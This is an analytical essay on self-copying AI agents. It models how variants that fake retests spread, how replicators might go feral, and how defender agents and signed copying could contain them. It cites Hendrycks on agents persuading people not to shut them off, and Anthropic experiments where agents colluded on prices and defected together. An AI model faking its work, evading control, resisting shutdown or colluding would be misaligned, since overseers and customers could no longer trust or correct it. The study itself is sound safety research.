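In early 2026, a developer was promoting Automaton, a project to create agents that fund themselves, copy themselves and run on their own. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, publicly argued that this was a bad idea, though it superficially resembled some of his own ideas. He did not change the developer's mind.

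An agent of this kind could meet some of the conditions for good behaviour. It could get the host's consent by renting servers openly, and it could use only what it paid for. Recalling it would be a problem, because no owner would have the authority to stop all its copies. If honest sales were its only income, customers could stop a bad agent by no longer buying from it, but an agent with another source of money could carry on.

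Fraud, theft and blackmail make up a small part of the economy compared with trade that benefits both sides. Supporters of independent replicators argue that if this remains true, most replicators should live by honest trade, and people should be glad to deal with them.

This argument depends on how easily replicators can enter honest trade compared with fraud. Suppose they multiply until their income only just covers their running costs, so the number of copies in each activity is proportional to the income they earn from it. If 99% of the money is in honest trade and 1% in fraud, and replicators capture the same fraction of both, then 99% of them will be honest. But an unknown agent with no bank account or references may find fraud much easier to enter. If replicators capture 0.1% of honest trade and 10% of fraud, about half of them will be fraudulent.

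These percentages are invented, but they suggest that a society can increase the honest fraction by making it easy for replicators to register, open accounts and build reputations. Shutting them out of legal business may leave mostly criminal ones. An honest majority wouldn't be enough by itself. If 1% of 10,000 replicators are fraudulent and each of those contacts 1,000 people a day, they still make 100,000 fraud attempts daily.

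### What self-copying adds

A cloud customer can already get as many identical repair agents as the work requires by using a scheduler that tells the host to start more copies. A test of one copy still applies to the rest, the service still survives a broken machine, and competition still lowers the price. The scheduler also adjusts the number of copies to match demand, so nobody has to plan ahead. The five claims therefore support making copies cheap and plentiful, but they give little reason to let agents decide when to copy themselves.

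Designers of molecular manufacturing faced the same question. In 1991–1992, Eric Drexler designed a factory in which many specialised devices together make all the parts for more devices of every type, so the factory can grow or build a second factory. Only the factory as a whole has the productivity of a replicator, and Freitas and Merkle note that no single device in it can replicate itself.

The financial case for self-replication is strong for physical factories, at least. A semiconductor plant can't build another semiconductor plant, so each new generation of production lines costs more. Freitas and Merkle argue that machines able to build their own kind could become as cheap as their products. They call this "exponential assembly" to avoid confusion with living things, which carry their own instructions. Software doesn't have the same problem, since any host can copy a file at almost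 no cost, whether or not the file contains an agent that can copy itself.

An agent may notice a need for more copies before its host does. For example, a repair agent might recognise from the first few failures that thousands will follow. It can then send the host a request, and a standing rule can allow such requests immediately, up to a limit such as 50 copies. This uses the agent's judgement without giving it the final decision.

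Self-copying has a clearer advantage when a program must reach many machines quickly. Suppose each copy takes a minute to send and start, and a central server can handle 100 machines at a time. The server would take about a week to reach a million machines. If every copy started another each minute, the program would reach them in 20 minutes. An urgent security patch might justify self-copying, with the owners' consent. The copies still don't need to choose their targets. The host can give the first copy a list of machines, and each copy can pass half of its remaining list to the next one, so copying ends when the list runs out. The worm that tested Xerox's network used even fewer replicators, with three segments loading the test program onto all the other machines.

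Agents may also need to copy themselves where nobody can reach them in time. A distant spacecraft, or a region cut off by a storm, might lose many machines, including the one that runs the scheduler. A repair agent that could copy itself to any surviving machine would then be very useful. Its owner could still limit the number of copies before contact was lost, and confine them to machines that belong to the mission or have agreed to host them.

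An emulated person's power to decide whether she is copied matters for its own sake, since it stops others from copying her against her will. A host could still refuse to run a copy she wanted.

The last case is a service that no single party should control. Five rival firms might want an agent to keep shared records, but none would trust another to run the scheduler. An agent that maintained its own copies on all five networks would survive if one firm went bankrupt or tried to shut it down. The firms could still have a way to recall it, for example an order signed by any three of them. Each firm could remove the copy from its own machines but could not stop the service everywhere alone.

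## Whether replicators stay well behaved

The record-keeping agent that five rival firms share might serve them well at first but badly after a thousand generations of copying, even if no one attacks it. Its copies may vary and pass on their variations. If keeping records uses resources that a copy could otherwise use to replicate, a variant that skips this work makes more copies of itself than the others do, and the record-keeping gradually disappears.

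### Selection against service

Suppose a repair agent retests each website after fixing it, and one copy in a million drops the retest when it edits its own instructions. The time saved lets this variant multiply 5% faster per generation. As in the replicator equation, the ratio of variant to ordinary copies then grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation. It starts at 1 to 999,999, so the variant reaches half of the population when 1.05ᵗ = 999,999, which gives t = ln 999,999 / ln 1.05, or about 283 generations.

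The variant that skips the retest stays below 1% of copies for the first 189 generations. If a generation is a day, an inspector who examines 100 random copies after five months has a 14% chance of finding one that skips it. Less than five months after that inspection, half of all copies skip the retest.

Payment for service can reverse the advantage of skipping the retest. Suppose each copy gets 21 units of free computing time per generation and the retest uses one. A copy that retests has 20 units left for copying, and one that doesn't has 21, which is the 5% advantage. If customers also pay 3 units for properly tested repairs, which copy ends up with more depends on how often customers notice a faked retest.

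| Arrangement | Units left for copying if the copy retests | Units left if it skips |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | 20 | 21 |
| Customers pay 3 and catch every fake | 23 | 21 |
| Customers pay 3 and miss four fakes in five | 23 | 23.4 |

If customers pay p for a service that costs c, and they miss a fraction q of fakes, an agent earns more by skipping the work when q > 1 − c/p. For the repair agent, that threshold is two-thirds, and it would rise to nine-tenths if customers paid 10 units instead of 3. Customers who pay well above cost can therefore check less carefully without making fakes more profitable than real work. But a website's owner may not notice a security hole for years, so payment works much better for services whose results customers can easily see.

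Copies that skip the retest will persist if new ones keep arising, even if checks catch every fake. With every fake caught, these copies leave 8.7% fewer successors than the rest. If one ordinary copy in 10,000 drops the retest each generation, the share that skip it settles at about 0.0001/0.087 of the population, or about 1,150 in a million copies.

*Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) proves a related result about copies that break a rule on replication. These copies can become more numerous even if each leaves fewer than one successor on average, because a growing population of permitted copies keeps producing them. For example, suppose permitted copies increase by 10% a generation, one in 1,000 of them starts a forbidden copy, and each forbidden copy leaves half a successor on average. There will soon be one forbidden copy for about every 600 permitted ones, and both groups will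 grow by 10% a generation. Removing forbidden copies faster or allowing fewer permitted ones would reduce the number of forbidden copies.

### Parasites in Tierra and Stringmol

No one seems to have run a service of AI agents for hundreds of generations, but artificial-life researchers have run simpler programs for that many generations. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, the biologist Thomas Ray describes Tierra, a simulation in which short programs copied themselves and competed for processing time and memory. He started it with a program of 80 instructions. Random changes produced variants, and a routine called the reaper killed programs to make room for others.

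Tierra's programs had no task except copying themselves, so selection favoured faster copying. The smallest self-copying program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger. Parasites also evolved, including a 45-instruction program that had lost its own copying code and used a neighbour's. Other programs then evolved immunity. Ray (1996), in *Ecological Evolution*, lists cooperation and cheating among the later adaptations.

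Parasites weren't entirely destructive. When Ray (1995) regenerated a community of programs with this parasite added, 16 sizes of program remained after 30 million instructions. He suggested it might be a "keystone" parasite, one that helps a community stay diverse.

Parasites did more damage in Stringmol, a later system in which each program copies other programs instead of itself. *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* (Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg, 2021) describes an experiment that began with a hand-written program that attaches to another and copies it one instruction at a time, with occasional errors. Parasites appeared almost immediately. They kept the part needed for attaching but lost the part that copies, so they were shorter and quicker to copy.

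In earlier Stringmol experiments, any program could meet any other. Parasites soon used up the replicators they depended on, and everything died out. In the 2021 experiments, the programs were on a grid and could attach only to neighbours. Even so, 12 of the 20 runs ended in extinction, and parasites wiped out about half of the populations early on. In the surviving runs, replicators spread into empty space while parasites caught up with them, but some replicators stayed ahead long enough to evolve defences.

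One defence was to copy more slowly. Suppose a replicator takes 100 steps to copy itself and a parasite takes 50, so the parasite multiplies twice as fast. If the copying program first spends 100 steps rewriting itself, the times become 200 and 150, and the parasite is only a third faster. This wasted time on every copy, but it kept some replicators alive.

Replicators also evolved a check on what they copied. The copying program handed control to its partner and continued only if the partner handed control back, which short parasites couldn't do. New parasites soon passed the check because they came from mutated replicators and had inherited the code to do so. In the run that Hickinbotham and colleagues examined most closely, two further checks made parasites almost as long as replicators, and only 323 of 5,671 reactions were parasitic. With so few parasites left, replicators without the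 full defences did better than those with them, and parasites returned.

Some of this probably applies to AI agents. A fraudulent repair agent may well descend from an honest one and carry the same name and references. Checking its ancestry would then miss the fraud, so customers have to test its work. A host that hasn't seen a bad copy in two years may also be tempted to stop testing. Dividing agents among separate networks could help, as the grid did, because a bad variant would have to take over each network in turn.

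Conditions in Stringmol were harsher in other ways than those a commercial service would face. Its replicators copied other programs without getting anything in return, and they had no customers who could stop paying if they worked badly. No one restored the original program when its descendants went wrong, whereas a company can restart a service from a stored version.

### Language models that evolve

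In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) ran similar experiments with tiny language models, most of them far too small to hold a conversation. In the main design, each model writes out a program that trains its successor, and errors in the writing act as mutations. One lineage carried 100 facts and could answer questions about them, but the answers had no effect on which copies continued. After 300 steps, 26 facts had changed and the model answered only 84 of the 100 questions.

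Another lineage carried a controller for a game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. Hintze continued this lineage from the best-scoring copy that could still reproduce. The controller started at chance level and was perfect by step 107. So the lineage got better at the skill that determined which copies continued, while the knowledge that didn't affect copying decayed. This supports the argument about payment, though Hintze followed only one lineage of each type.

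Selecting for the wrong thing can be worse than not selecting at all. In an earlier trial, Hintze chose parents by speed of replication alone. By generation 17, 99 of the 100 parents were a variant that barely trained its successors. Its offspring couldn't replicate, and the population died out in the next generation. A platform that paid repair agents for each job they closed, without checking the website, could likewise fill up with agents that close jobs quickly without repairing anything.

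### Bred or feral

Hendrycks expects market competition to favour bad behaviour. In his example, some firms tell their agents never to break the law, and less responsible firms tell theirs not to get caught. The less responsible firms' agents have more options, so those firms do better whenever an undetected offence would help, and the careful firms fall behind. He also thinks competition will favour agents that persuade people not to switch them off.

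Boudry and Friederich (2024) reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that this prediction fits blind selection, where no one chooses which variants reproduce. Dogs meet the same minimal conditions for natural selection as wolves, but breeders kept aggressive dogs from reproducing and many breeds became meek. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems have been domesticated in this sense, because people decide which ones to train, release and withdraw.

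Domestication doesn't make AI systems safe, since an army could breed lethal ones, as people bred fighting dogs. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether market competition is enough to produce selfish agents while people still control the copying.

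The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios, according to The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. But they think the comparison with domestic animals is too reassuring. Anyone can copy and modify an open model, so the many people doing this may act more like an ecosystem than a single breeder. Farmers also selected animals for traits such as milk or fur, which don't help them escape, while people select AI systems for intelligence.

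Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that domestication never needed central control, since thousands of medieval farmers bred crops independently. He adds that chess programs became far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. The point about farmers seems right, but chess programs are a weak comparison for agents that rent servers and edit their own instructions, because a chess program can't use its skill to get more copies of itself.

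A replicator that finds its own hosts is perhaps most like a house cat. Boudry and Friederich note that biologists often regard cats as only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. People still influence which cats do well by feeding some and not others. Similarly, the replicator chooses where to apply, but a host can refuse it or remove it for bad work. If hosts do this carefully, they collectively act as breeders.

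Selection then depends heavily on the careless hosts. Suppose 950 of 1,000 hosts inspect the work and remove any copy that skips it, while 50 never look. Variants that skip the work can occupy at most those 50 hosts for long, and those best at finding careless hosts will spread there. Hendrycks's picture fits much better on hijacked devices, where no host has agreed to anything.

### Copying checked against a signed master

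Exact copying would prevent bad variants from arising. If the files are signed, a host can refuse any copy that differs from the developer's master version. Suppose random errors change one bit in a trillion. A 50-kilobyte set of files has 400,000 bits, so about one copy in 2.5 million would contain an error, and the signature check would catch practically all of these faulty copies.

Hintze points out that a model which copies its weights exactly can replicate but can't evolve. In one experiment, models copied their weights with small random changes. At the highest mutation rate, most of the 100 populations died out, but 12 survived by disabling the line of code that made the changes. Because mutations so often broke the other copies, the ones that didn't mutate spread. This seems less likely with agent files, which usually still work after a change. A lineage that stops mutating also keeps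 any bad behavior it already has.

Exact copying also doesn't control how common each approved version becomes. Suppose hosts accept two signed versions of an agent. Version 1 makes an unauthorised copy in 0.1% of cases and version 2 in 2%, and a regulator wants the average rate across all copies to stay below 0.5%. While version 2 makes up 1% of copies, the average is about 0.12%. If version 2 multiplies faster, the average passes the limit once version 2 exceeds about 21% of copies, even though no agent has changed. Cadotte proves that selection can break a certified limit in this way, so testing each version once isn't enough.

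The more serious difficulty is that useful agents don't stay identical to a master copy. An agent that improves its own instructions no longer matches the signature, and a host that checks only at the start won't detect later changes. Copies with unchanged instructions also gather different histories. For example, one may work for clients who inspect every repair and another for clients who never do.

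If every new copy started from the master without its parent's notes, selection would no longer spread a habit such as skipping the retest. But each copy could still pick up the habit itself, and it would lose what its parent knew about clients.

A compromise would be to pass on client records but not other notes. This is hard to enforce because a language model can treat any text as guidance. The note "this client never checks the retest" is an accurate client record, but it also gives the next copy a reason to skip the retest.

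### Replicators that hunt replicators

Since some harmful replicators may appear anyway, defenders could use other replicators to find and remove them. Boudry thinks people would need obedient AI systems to hunt feral ones. He expects a contest like the one between malware and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without either side winning permanently. That record is encouraging, but it comes from ordinary malware, which doesn't redesign itself intelligently.

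A common-sense objection is that defenders would lose, because they spend resources on hunting while their targets can spend everything on copying. This is another case of selection against service, and it would be a serious problem if defenders and targets had to compete for the same machines and support themselves in the same way.

Defenders don't need to multiply as fast as their targets, though. Suppose harmful copies are scattered among 60,000 machines and each leaves 1.2 successors per generation. Their number falls if defenders remove more than a sixth of them each generation, which takes a little over 10,000 random, reliable inspections. If each defender can inspect 50 machines per generation, about 200 defenders are enough, whether there are 100 harmful copies or 10,000.

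Hosts could start those 200 defenders and give them free computing time, much as a body feeds its immune cells. A signed credential would let other hosts recognise and admit a defender, and an expiry date would limit the harm if the credential were stolen. Letting defenders copy themselves adds little unless an outbreak spreads faster than hosts can respond. Immune cells can become cancerous, as in leukaemia, so defenders that do copy themselves need the same checks as other replicators. They also need the hosts' consent. The Welchia worm spread without it and did more damage to the US Navy's network than the worm it was meant to remove.

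If defenders get a bounty for each harmful copy they remove, their income falls as they succeed, and they have a reason to leave some copies running. A fixed fee for each machine inspected avoids both problems, but hosts would have to check that the inspections took place. They could plant harmless test programs and count how many the defenders find.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

Exact copying makes bad variants less likely, but it also makes all the copies more likely to fail together. The earlier estimate that three repair agents would all be down only one hour in 8,000 is correct only if they fail independently. If a tenth of each copy's 5% downtime comes from faults that hit every copy at once, all three are down about one hour in 200. Adding seven more identical copies barely changes this, because the shared faults still stop all ten.

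Copies can fail together even when their files contain no obvious fault. In an early version of the experiment where agents built a computer game, Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at once. Eighteen of them gave the same name to their branch, a separate line of work on the shared program. When Anthropic asked another group to build something impressive, over half chose one of two types of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

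Agents that pick the same branch name do little harm, but the same tendency could overload a shared resource. If 30 agents choose among ten servers at random, each server gets three agents on average. If 18 choose the same server, it gets six times that load while others are idle. The agents in Anthropic's server conflict also reacted alike, all quickly assuming that the others were obstructing them on purpose.

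Anthropic's agents also settled on one strategy in a repeated game like Axelrod's, and all defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's rewards. With Axelrod's payoffs, this would cut each agent's score from 3 points a round to 1. In a mixed population, some agents might have kept cooperating.

Similar agents may also fail to compete. Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a pricing game where each had the same costs and tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't communicate directly, they still matched prices to the penny through a public list. This weakens the argument that copying makes services cheap, at least when rival suppliers all run on the same model. It also makes payment a poorer safeguard, because customers can't punish bad service by switching to a rival that behaves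 the same way.

Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in the experiment, because they will have different histories and many will run on other companies' models. That seems right for agents in general, but copies of one repair agent, all started from the same master on the day of a faulty update, would be running under conditions close to the experiment's.

Keeping more than one version can reduce the risk. If two repair agents had unrelated faults and each ran three copies as above, all six copies would be down together only about one hour in 39,000. The two would need different developers and preferably different underlying models, since a model's mistakes may show up in every agent that uses it. A copy that reviews another copy's repairs may also overlook what the first one missed.

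Someone may have to pay to keep the second version in use. If it costs 5% more to run and handles a third of the repairs, the total cost rises by less than 2%. That seems a reasonable price for a service that many others depend on.
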